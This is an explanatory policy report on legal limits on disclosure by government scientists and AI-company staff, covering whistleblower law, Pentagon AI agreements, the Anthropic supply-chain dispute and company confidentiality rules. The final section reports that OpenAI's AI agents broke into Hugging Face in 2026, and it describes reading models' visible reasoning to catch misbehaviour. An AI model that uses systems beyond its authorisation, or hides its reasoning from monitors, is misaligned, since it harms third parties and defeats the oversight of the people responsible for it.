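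GAO's 2016 review of the Energy Department, whose contractors run the nuclear weapons laboratories, gives some reason to distrust the department's protection of contractor staff. In twenty years the department issued two violation notices to contractors for unlawful retaliation. It did little about contractors whose staff were afraid to raise concerns, partly because it had never defined what counted as evidence of such fear. In 2013 it also decided that it lacked the authority to enforce part of its policy against retaliation over nuclear safety, which it had previously enforced.

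The figures for intelligence agencies are worse. In 2018 the news site the Daily Beast described an unfinished review by the intelligence community's inspector general of 190 reprisal complaints at six agencies. The agencies had found for the whistleblower in only one case, which took 742 days. Many of the other 189 complaints may have been weak, but probably not all of them were, and the agencies were judging their own managers.

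An inspector general who upholds a complaint may still be unable to get it to Congress. In August 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint about President Trump and Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence did not forward it within seven days, because Justice Department lawyers advised him that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The congressional intelligence committees received it in late September, after a public dispute. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April, and in January 2025 he dismissed about 17 other inspectors general at once. A federal judge later found those dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

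Inspectors general investigate and make recommendations, but they cannot order an agency to change its policy. If the researcher's report succeeded completely, she would keep her job, but the agency could still decline to follow the recommendation about the model.

Some agencies have separate channels for disagreement that involves no wrongdoing. The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could send objections to senior officials and receive a reply. The historian Hannah Gurman argued that officials wanted it largely to contain dissent and prevent leaks. In July 2021, 23 diplomats in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government might soon collapse, as it did a month later. The department resisted showing their cable to a congressional committee until 2023, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissenters.

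The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has a channel better suited to scientists. An employee who disagrees with a technical decision can file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel reviews and the commission can publish with the author's consent. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that its reactors should shut down until the operator showed they could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The commission rejected his view in 2014 but released the documents, so outside seismologists could judge both sides, whereas no comparable process would let them see a classified test.

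### The contractors' bill of 2026

The Senate passed S. 4631, the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), without objection on 21 May 2026. According to its official title, the bill is meant to provide protection "when a Federal employee orders a reprisal". Under current law, a company normally cannot excuse a reprisal by saying that an official requested it, but the National Law Review describes an exception for mandatory orders within the official's legal authority. The bill would close this exception by declaring that no official has authority to request a reprisal, and it would let inspectors general propose discipline for officials who do.

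The Senate's text, which Congress.wiki (2026) reproduces, would also protect people who refuse an order to break a law related to a contract. It would cover contractors themselves as well as their employees, and former employees who made their disclosure before they left. Companies could no longer use an arbitration agreement to keep a claim out of court. The most important change for cleared staff is that the text would delete the provisions that exclude the intelligence community.

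The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, by voice vote on 20 July. House Oversight Democrats, in *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presented the bill as closing loopholes that expose whistleblowers to retaliation. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, stated in *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026) that both versions ended the intelligence exemption. However, the House text in the Congressional Record (2026) leaves the exemption in place.

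On 30 November the House took up an amended version of the Senate's bill, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026). Glenn Grothman, a Wisconsin Republican, moved the bill and said an inspector general had found that missing protections discouraged contractors from coming forward. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, also supported it. The chair declared that the ayes had won the voice vote. Grothman then objected that too few members were present, a common way to obtain a recorded vote, and the House postponed the question, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

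The House Clerk (2026) logged no vote on the bill on 1 December, and its *Floor Activity Summary* (2026) shows none on 3 December. The House planned to resume legislative business on 8 December. Nobody in the debate spoke against the bill, so time is the main obstacle. The Senate must agree to any House amendment, and National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026) put the final stretch of this Congress at three weeks. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

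Even the Senate's version would keep the same list of permitted recipients for the researcher's disclosures, which excludes the press, and the same test for danger. Her right to refuse would cover unlawful orders but not a lawful deployment she thought reckless. The bill also does not mention clearances, and an agency could withdraw hers without asking her employer for anything.

### The United Kingdom

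Britain relies more on criminal law. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for current and former members of the intelligence services to disclose anything about their work without authority, even if the disclosure does no harm. Civil servants and government contractors commit a crime only if they make a damaging disclosure in a field such as defence, which includes weapons research. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

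The Act contains no public interest defence, which would let defendants argue in court that the public needed to know. An older law had left some room for one. In 1985 a jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a defence official who had sent a member of Parliament papers about the sinking of an Argentine cruiser in the Falklands War, although the judge had all but told it to convict. The government refused to include the defence when it rewrote the law four years later.

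David Shayler, a former officer of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, gave documents to a newspaper in 1997 and said that he was exposing wrongdoing. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that he could not argue that he had acted in the public interest, and that this did not violate his right to free expression. The judges reasoned that the ban on disclosure was not absolute, because Shayler could have complained to senior officials or the police, or asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. A jury convicted him, and he received a six-month sentence.

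The judges' reasoning depends on those channels working, but the court did not require evidence that they did. Prosecutors have sometimes avoided the issue. In 2004 they dropped their case against Katharine Gun, a translator at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, who had admitted leaking an American request for help in spying on United Nations delegations before the Iraq war.

British employment law gives contractors and cleared staff only limited protection. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, and in some circumstances it protects disclosures to the press. But it does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, and it excludes staff of the intelligence services.

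In 2020 the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, proposed a public interest defence. Defendants would have to prove that it was in the public interest both for the recipient to have the information and for the defendant to disclose it in the way they did. The Commission also proposed an independent commissioner to investigate concerns that people could not lawfully raise in public. In exchange, prosecutors would no longer have to prove that a disclosure caused damage, only that the defendant knew or had reason to believe that it would, and the most serious cases could bring longer sentences.

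The government resisted the defence, arguing in 2021 that people who disclose secrets can rarely judge the harm accurately, much as the American Supreme Court had reasoned about Frank Snepp. Parliament then passed the National Security Act 2023, which replaced the older spying laws but left the 1989 Act in force without adding the defence or the commissioner. A scientist at a British defence contractor who published a damaging test result could therefore still go to prison, even if the jury thought the public needed to see it.

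## Government contracts with AI developers

Besides protecting classified information, a developer that sells AI models to the government may have to promise to keep quiet about unclassified work. If it does, it binds its employees to that promise through their contracts and company rules.

### Clauses that cover unclassified work

The broadest promise of this kind is a standard clause in the Pentagon's purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). *Disclosure of Information* (2016), clause 252.204-7000, bars a contractor from releasing "any unclassified information" about the contract or a related programme to anyone outside its organisation. The ban does not apply if the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, has approved the release in writing, if the information is already public, or if the officer has determined in writing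 that the project is fundamental research.

A company must apply at least ten business days before the release and say what it wants to disclose, how and why. The clause sets no deadline for the officer's answer and lists no grounds for refusal. The main contractor must also repeat the clause in its agreements with subcontractors, which makes it a flow-down clause.

Suppose the hypothetical researcher had tested her company's model on an unclassified Pentagon system and it had failed. Her secrecy agreement would not cover the result, but this clause would. Only the company can ask for approval to publish it, and the company may not want to publicise the failure. She could still criticise the deployment using public facts, and the contractor reprisal statutes would protect her if she reported the failure to an inspector general. If she published the result without approval, she would be more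 likely to lose her job than to face prosecution, and her employer might lose the contract.

The clause has a sensible purpose, since individually harmless details can together reveal a secret. But a contracting officer can withhold approval without describing any damage that disclosure would cause, while an official who classifies a document must describe it.

The exception for fundamental research comes from a directive that President Reagan issued in 1985. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and it tells agencies to classify results if national security requires control. The Department of Defense (2013) rewrote the disclosure clause to account for these projects. The agency, the contractor and the researcher must negotiate a project's status, and the contracting officer must confirm it in writing. A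 scientist who gets an awkward result therefore cannot simply declare afterwards that the work was fundamental research.

Universities watch for such clauses because they can affect who may work on a project. Louisiana Tech University (2019) gives its staff a checklist that asks, among other things, whether a sponsor bars foreign citizens from the project's data or may claim the results as trade secrets. The checklist cites the Pentagon's disclosure clause as an example of a restriction on release. If any answer is yes, the project may lose the exemption from export controls that lets foreign students take part without a licence, so the university tries to negotiate different wording. A company that does not plan to publish has less reason to object to these clauses.

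Other rules cover "controlled unclassified information", sensitive material that a law or government-wide policy protects without classifying it. A separate DFARS clause requires contractors to keep the defence version on secured computers and report break-ins within 72 hours. This material can include technical data that the contractor's own staff produce. Under the disclosure clause, a project that involves any of it cannot count as fundamental research.

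Publicity clauses are usually narrow. A standard clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, forbids advertising that implies the government endorses a product. Other agencies ask to approve press releases that mention a contract. These rules mainly limit promotion, but a company that needs permission for a press release is unlikely to let an engineer discuss the same contract with a reporter.

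The Pentagon's 2025 deals with AI developers were "other transaction" agreements, which Congress allows for prototypes. Most ordinary purchasing rules do not apply to these agreements, so the disclosure clause binds a developer only if the parties include it. They can do so easily. *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement*, from the defence manufacturer Textron Systems, copies the Pentagon's clause almost word for word, replacing "contract" with "agreement".

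### What the 2025 agreements contained

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million over two years. The public announcements contained little detail. The Intercept sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that the government released, many of them heavily redacted.

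The companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned uses included logistics, intelligence, "warfighting" and automated decisions. These prototypes became the basis of the tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks. The researcher Sophia Goodfriend told The Intercept that the records appeared to be the first to spell out the extent of the collaboration. The records came out in September 2026, fourteen months after the companies signed. By then the government had released OpenAI's agreement for classified networks, but The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent agreements.

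Outsiders cannot resolve a dispute over the wording of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that an amended agreement called for a model with "minimal refusal rates" for Pentagon users. OpenAI said that the language came from an early draft, that the company had rejected it, and that the final agreement left it out. The Pentagon also denied agreeing to the language.

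There is some evidence against the denials. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the released papers carried a draft marking. A separate paper that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February referred to the amendment by the same version number. A government lawyer confirmed that the text was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. But officials sometimes release the wrong file, and a draft and a final text can share a version number. Publishing the executed clause would settle the matter, but an OpenAI employee who had seen it could not publish it without the company's permission.

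### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

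In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put the same provision into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also thought that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

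The Pentagon mainly argued that it, and not its supplier, should decide how the military used Claude. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Commanders and elected officials are accountable for military decisions in a way that a company is not. Officials had also disagreed with Anthropic about whether its terms barred a particular overseas operation, and they did not want to discover a limit during an operation. But Anthropic was refusing to sell its product for two uses, and the Pentagon could buy from other companies, as Hegseth pointed out.

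Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. Alternatively, he said, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

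The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. On 3 March he made a formal determination, and the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

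### Two courts disagree

The government acted under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The statute before her, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns sabotage by an adversary, and she found that it did not cover a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

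Lin also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. In a four-page memorandum justifying its actions, the Pentagon had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memorandum was written after two of the three actions Lin was reviewing. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating with the company immediately after calling it a danger. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could use broad penalties against a critic.

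On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic, whatever its motive, did this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, and that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk the designation.

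The two courts also disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the designation had harmed the company, but saw "no causal connection" between the speech and the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In the court's view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. That is a good explanation of why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it does not explain why officials cited the company's statements to the press in their justification, or why the government tried to stop contractors from using Claude in unrelated business.

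A company brought both cases, so neither directly protects individual scientists, but the outcomes affect what a developer's managers will tolerate from staff. Lin's ruling gives a contractor grounds to sue if the government punishes it for public criticism. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the government defeat such a claim by pointing to a contract dispute that happened at the same time.

Lin's permanent injunction was still in place in October, but so was the designation that the D.C. Circuit had upheld, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The Pentagon could therefore still keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

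Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons later, and that no company could promise safe products if a safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

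### What OpenAI and Google signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks on the night of 27 February, hours after Trump's order against Anthropic. Under the part of the text it published, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Critics objected that this limit only restated existing rules, some of which the Pentagon can rewrite. Within days OpenAI added a sentence ruling out the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

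OpenAI argued that its protections were stronger than a list of forbidden uses because it would run the models in its own cloud, keep control of its safety filters and involve engineers with security clearances. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had wanted to calm the conflict between the government and the industry. He later conceded that the company should not have rushed the announcement.

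Google did not publish its April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. According to press reports, the agreement allows the Pentagon to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". It states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it also gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and requires Google to help adjust safety settings at the government's request. Google said that supplying its commercial models on standard terms was a responsible way to support national security.

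Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all objected in some form to mass surveillance and to weapons without human control, but they differed on who would decide whether a use was acceptable. Anthropic wanted to prohibit these uses even when they were lawful. OpenAI accepted the legal standard and relied on its engineers and filters to notice abuse. Google, if the reports are accurate, stated an expectation but gave up any power to stop a lawful use that went against it.

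Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its limits technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have relied on the Pentagon to honour them. OpenAI's filters could work without that trust, but they also restrict what a model will do for the government. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, a future defence secretary who disliked those filters might call them manipulation too.

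### Staff protest in 2018 and 2026

In 2018, employee protests led Google to decide not to renew a military AI contract. The contract was for Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage using image recognition. Google's role became widely known in March, after employees discussed it on an internal mailing list and the news site Gizmodo reported it. About 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Google told staff of its decision in June. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

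The victory did not last, as other companies took over the work on Maven and Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

The 2026 protests began before Google had signed an agreement for classified use. In late February, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to keep the same two limits as Anthropic. In March, a group from both companies, writing "in their personal capacities", filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Some OpenAI researchers criticised their company's deal on social media, and Caitlin Kalinowski resigned over it.

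The letter that more than 600 Google employees signed in April had a narrower target than the Maven letter. It argued that on a classified network, harmful uses could occur without Google knowing or being able to stop them, so refusing classified work was the only way to be sure of avoiding them. The court record in Anthropic's case supports the factual part of this argument. Anthropic had made limits on surveillance and weapons uses a condition of its business, but even before the dispute it could not see what the Pentagon did with its model.

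The argument is less conclusive about whether Google should have refused. Companies supply governments with many products whose use they cannot watch, including computers and aircraft engines. The employees' case depends on AI being different, either because it fails in ways its users don't expect or because it makes mass surveillance cheap. Amodei made both claims to the Pentagon, which answered that the law already limits surveillance and the use of weapons, and that commanders, courts and Congress are responsible for enforcing it.

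Google went ahead with the agreement. The April letter had far fewer signatures than the 2018 one, and the share of employees who signed fell from almost 5 percent of about 85,000 to about a third of 1 percent of about 190,000. Staff may have come to accept military work, or they may be more afraid to object. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 in a different dispute, which probably did not make its staff more willing to object.

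Google also had less reason to give way in 2026 than in 2018. Maven was a small contract, and the government did not penalize Google for refusing it. By April 2026, Google had seen the Pentagon exclude a competitor that insisted on limits.

The *Financial Times* reported that about 300 London staff at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, sought to join the Communication Workers Union in spring 2025, partly because Google had dropped its pledge on weapons. The drive continued in 2026. British law forbids employers to dismiss people for joining a union, which gives members some protection that signing a letter does not. But when a union wins recognition through the statutory procedure, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could recognise the union and still refuse to discuss its work with the Pentagon.

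### What staff could know and say

Most employees of the four companies learned about the 2025 agreements from the same brief announcements as everyone else. They could object to military work in principle, but not to particular terms, which the public did not see until The Intercept's lawsuit. Employees who worked on the negotiations would have known the terms, but they would have been subject to their company's confidentiality rules.

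Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon became public as they happened because both sides took the dispute to the press. Employees of other developers could read in January and February which two limits they disagreed on. The emails between Amodei and the Pentagon's negotiator, under-secretary Emil Michael, later entered the court record. Staff therefore know more about the failed agreement than about the signed ones, since a company that signs has little reason to sue and disclose its negotiations.

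OpenAI's staff saw the published extracts only after the company had agreed to them, but the extracts gave critics specific terms to dispute, and the company changed the wording within days. Google's employees wrote their letter during the negotiations, when an objection might have had the most effect, but they had to guess at the terms. After the signing, they had press reports of the wording, which Google had not published.

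Once the Pentagon uses a model on a classified network, what the developer's staff can learn about its use depends on whether they have clearances. An engineer without one may know the model's general weaknesses very well, and can publish research on them if the employer agrees, but cannot find out whether those weaknesses have caused harm. OpenAI's cleared engineers might see a misuse or failure but could not describe it to the colleagues who signed the open letter. They could report it to an inspector general or complain within the company.

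A protest like the one over Maven in 2018 would be much harder to organise over classified work, because colleagues would be less free to describe the project to each other.

### Executive Order 14438

Employees and companies can also take a concern to Congress, which funds these contracts. On 20 November 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which gives the White House a role in how contractors respond to Congress. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026), contractors and subcontractors must immediately notify the White House and the contracting agency of "any pending or future congressional request" about their communications or work with the executive branch. This duty applies even if the request seeks nothing confidential.

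Contractors must then follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege. If a company does not comply, the agency must consider sanctions, including ending its contracts and barring it from new ones (debarment). The sanctions are discretionary and the usual debarment procedures still apply, according to Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026). The order took effect immediately, but it set no deadline for the guidance it told the White House budget office to write.

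The administration justifies the order with an old argument about candour: if officials cannot rely on contractors to keep communications confidential, agencies will share less with them and government programmes will suffer. The administration also complained that Congress has been "harassing" private companies, according to FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. The order came six weeks before Democrats were due to take control of the House of Representatives on 3 January. On 9 November the White House counsel had warned Robert Garcia, the likely chair of the House's main oversight committee, that some expected investigative tactics could amount to "blatant criminality", according to Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026).

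Lawyers have raised several objections:

- Congress can still enforce a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. A contractor that withholds documents on White House instructions may face prosecution for contempt of Congress, and the order offers it no protection.
- The D.C. Circuit has held that the power to withhold information under executive privilege belongs to the president "and no one else". A contractor that relies on an agency's decision may therefore have no defence.
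- The order relies on a statute about efficient government purchasing, which may not authorise rules about answering Congress.
- It may violate contractors' own right to free speech.

National Law Review's *A Highwire Act* lists the last two among the likely grounds for a lawsuit. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the order was "clearly unconstitutional".

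The Justice Department supplied part of the order's legal basis in August. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress* reports that the department concluded privilege can cover presidential communications with private advisers if they are confidential, concern official presidential decisions, and involve or reflect communications with the president or direct advisers. A test report that an AI developer sends to a Pentagon programme office would rarely meet those conditions. The order is therefore easiest to defend for a small group of communications, but its notice requirement covers almost any congressional question about government work.

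The order requires contractors to give notice and follow instructions about privileged communications, but not to get permission to appear before Congress. MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* quotes Garcia as saying that it requires them "to get White House permission before complying with congressional oversight", which overstates the text. In practice the difference may be small, because the order sets no time limit for the White House to review a request, and a cautious company may still be waiting for an answer when the committee's deadline passes.

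The order's scope is also unclear. It does not define a "congressional request", so an informal letter from a single member may count, and Arnold & Porter's lawyers asked whether questions from GAO do. It does not expressly cover grants, according to Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Executive Order 14438 Creates New Notice And Coordination Requirements For Congressional Requests* (2026), so it may not apply to a university scientist with a federal grant, even though it applies to a colleague on a contract. JASON's members work through a contract managed by a non-profit company, so a committee's questions to that company about the group's plutonium study would probably trigger the notice requirement.

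The hypothetical researcher keeps her statutory right to report the failed test to a member of Congress, but using it would be riskier. If the committee then asked her employer for the test records, the company would have to tell the White House and the Pentagon, and officials could look for the source before Congress received any documents. Tillipman noted that the whistleblower statute protects people who disclose misconduct, but not a contractor that loses its contracts for answering a committee.

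### Government access to models before release

The June 2026 order, which encourages 30 days of early government access and calls for classified cyber tests, also covers models the government may not be buying.

The government decides whether anyone may publish the results of its classified tests. A developer may publish the results of tests it ran at its own expense and without government information. The two sets of results might disagree, for example if the government's tests show that a model can break into a kind of system that the developer's tests had found safe from it. The developer could then go on publishing its own result, while employees cleared to see the government's result could not correct it.

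Governments can publish the results of their tests on AI models, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in late 2024 after testing Anthropic and OpenAI models before release. Results of cyber tests are harder to publish, because a detailed report could show attackers which systems a model can break into. Officials could still publish a general finding, such as whether a model crossed a danger threshold, and keep the method secret.

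Without such a finding, the public would have to rely on what the company and the officials chose to report. A developer could announce that the government had tested its model without mentioning what the test had found, which would be as selective as Robert McNamara's 1967 account of his scientists' views on missile defence.

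## Confidentiality rules inside AI companies

An AI developer can restrict what its staff say even when no government secret is involved. If the hypothetical researcher had found the fault in a chatbot sold to the public, prosecutors would probably ignore what she told a reporter. Her employer could still dismiss or sue her, and might be able to take back part of her pay.

### What employees agree to

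New staff normally sign a confidentiality agreement that covers the company's unpublished code, test results and plans. The company doesn't need a particular reason to keep each item secret, as an official does when classifying a document. The agreements are meant to stop rivals from using the company's work, such as its training methods, but they also cover evidence that a product is dangerous.

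A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true and based on public facts. Companies usually ask for one when someone leaves, in return for money. It restricts public dissent more directly than a government secrecy agreement, under which Victor Marchetti, for example, could still criticise the CIA as long as he kept its secrets.

AI developers pay staff much of their income in equity, meaning shares or similar rights to part of the company's value. Equity is "vested" once an employee has worked long enough to own it. Staff of a private company can usually sell their equity only when the company arranges a sale, so the company can penalise former employees by excluding them.

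Most American employees also work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason, unless a statute or contract forbids it. A company can therefore usually dismiss a critic without showing that the critic broke a rule. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. They advocate stronger laws, but retaliation is hard to prove because the employer holds most of the evidence about its motives.

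Federal law makes one general exception to company secrecy. Since 2016, people have been immune from liability under trade secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The exception does not cover reports of dangers that no law forbids.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in 2024. The company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his equity was worth nearly two million dollars. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed, so the public could not tell whether a silent former employee had no criticisms or had agreed not to voice them.

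The news site Vox reported the terms that May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had Altman's signature. OpenAI dropped the threat to take back equity and released most former staff from their promises. Press coverage brought about these changes within days, but only because one person had been willing to give up the money.

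In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

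The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
2. It should let staff raise such concerns anonymously with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It should allow staff to raise them in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

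The last principle is the most demanding, since it would let an employee publish company secrets after deciding that the internal process had failed. The Supreme Court had refused to trust Frank Snepp with a similar judgement about the CIA's secrets. But the CIA answered to Congress and inspectors general, while no outside body had comparable authority over an AI developer.

OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Altman sat on the committee until September.

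### What the companies changed

In July 2024 other insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had stopped people from reporting to the commission, which regulates American financial markets and forbids such agreements. In October OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, which set out internal channels and confirmed that staff could report to government agencies.

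Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In its October 2024 safety policy, it promised not to impose such clauses in ways that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly, and not to stop anyone from disclosing that a clause existed. This promise comes close to the letter's first principle, but neither company accepted the fourth.

People who leave AI companies now seem freer to criticise the industry. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His post went viral (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Days later Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman said he would match the commitment.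 In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned and publicly criticised the industry's lack of care. The blogger thezvi quotes his statement at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

Current employees of AI companies also spoke out in 2026. In July more than a thousand signed an open letter calling for a slowdown. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, put the number of signers at 1,386 and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 percent of staff at the leading developers. Even if her guess is too high, the share was far larger than the third of 1 percent of Google employees who had signed the April letter against classified work. The July letter asked for government action on the whole industry, so signers did not have to oppose a contract their own employer was about to sign.

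### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang, a programme manager on its safety team, and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. That July, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that assesses the risk of humans losing control of AI, to investigate. Korbak was METR's main technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

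The three had also been arguing about the design of future models. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and safety staff read these steps to catch misbehaviour. In August Balesni and some colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to build models that hide this reasoning. Balesni said he removed company secrets from the proposal and showed it to Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt. METR had brought in Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face investigation.

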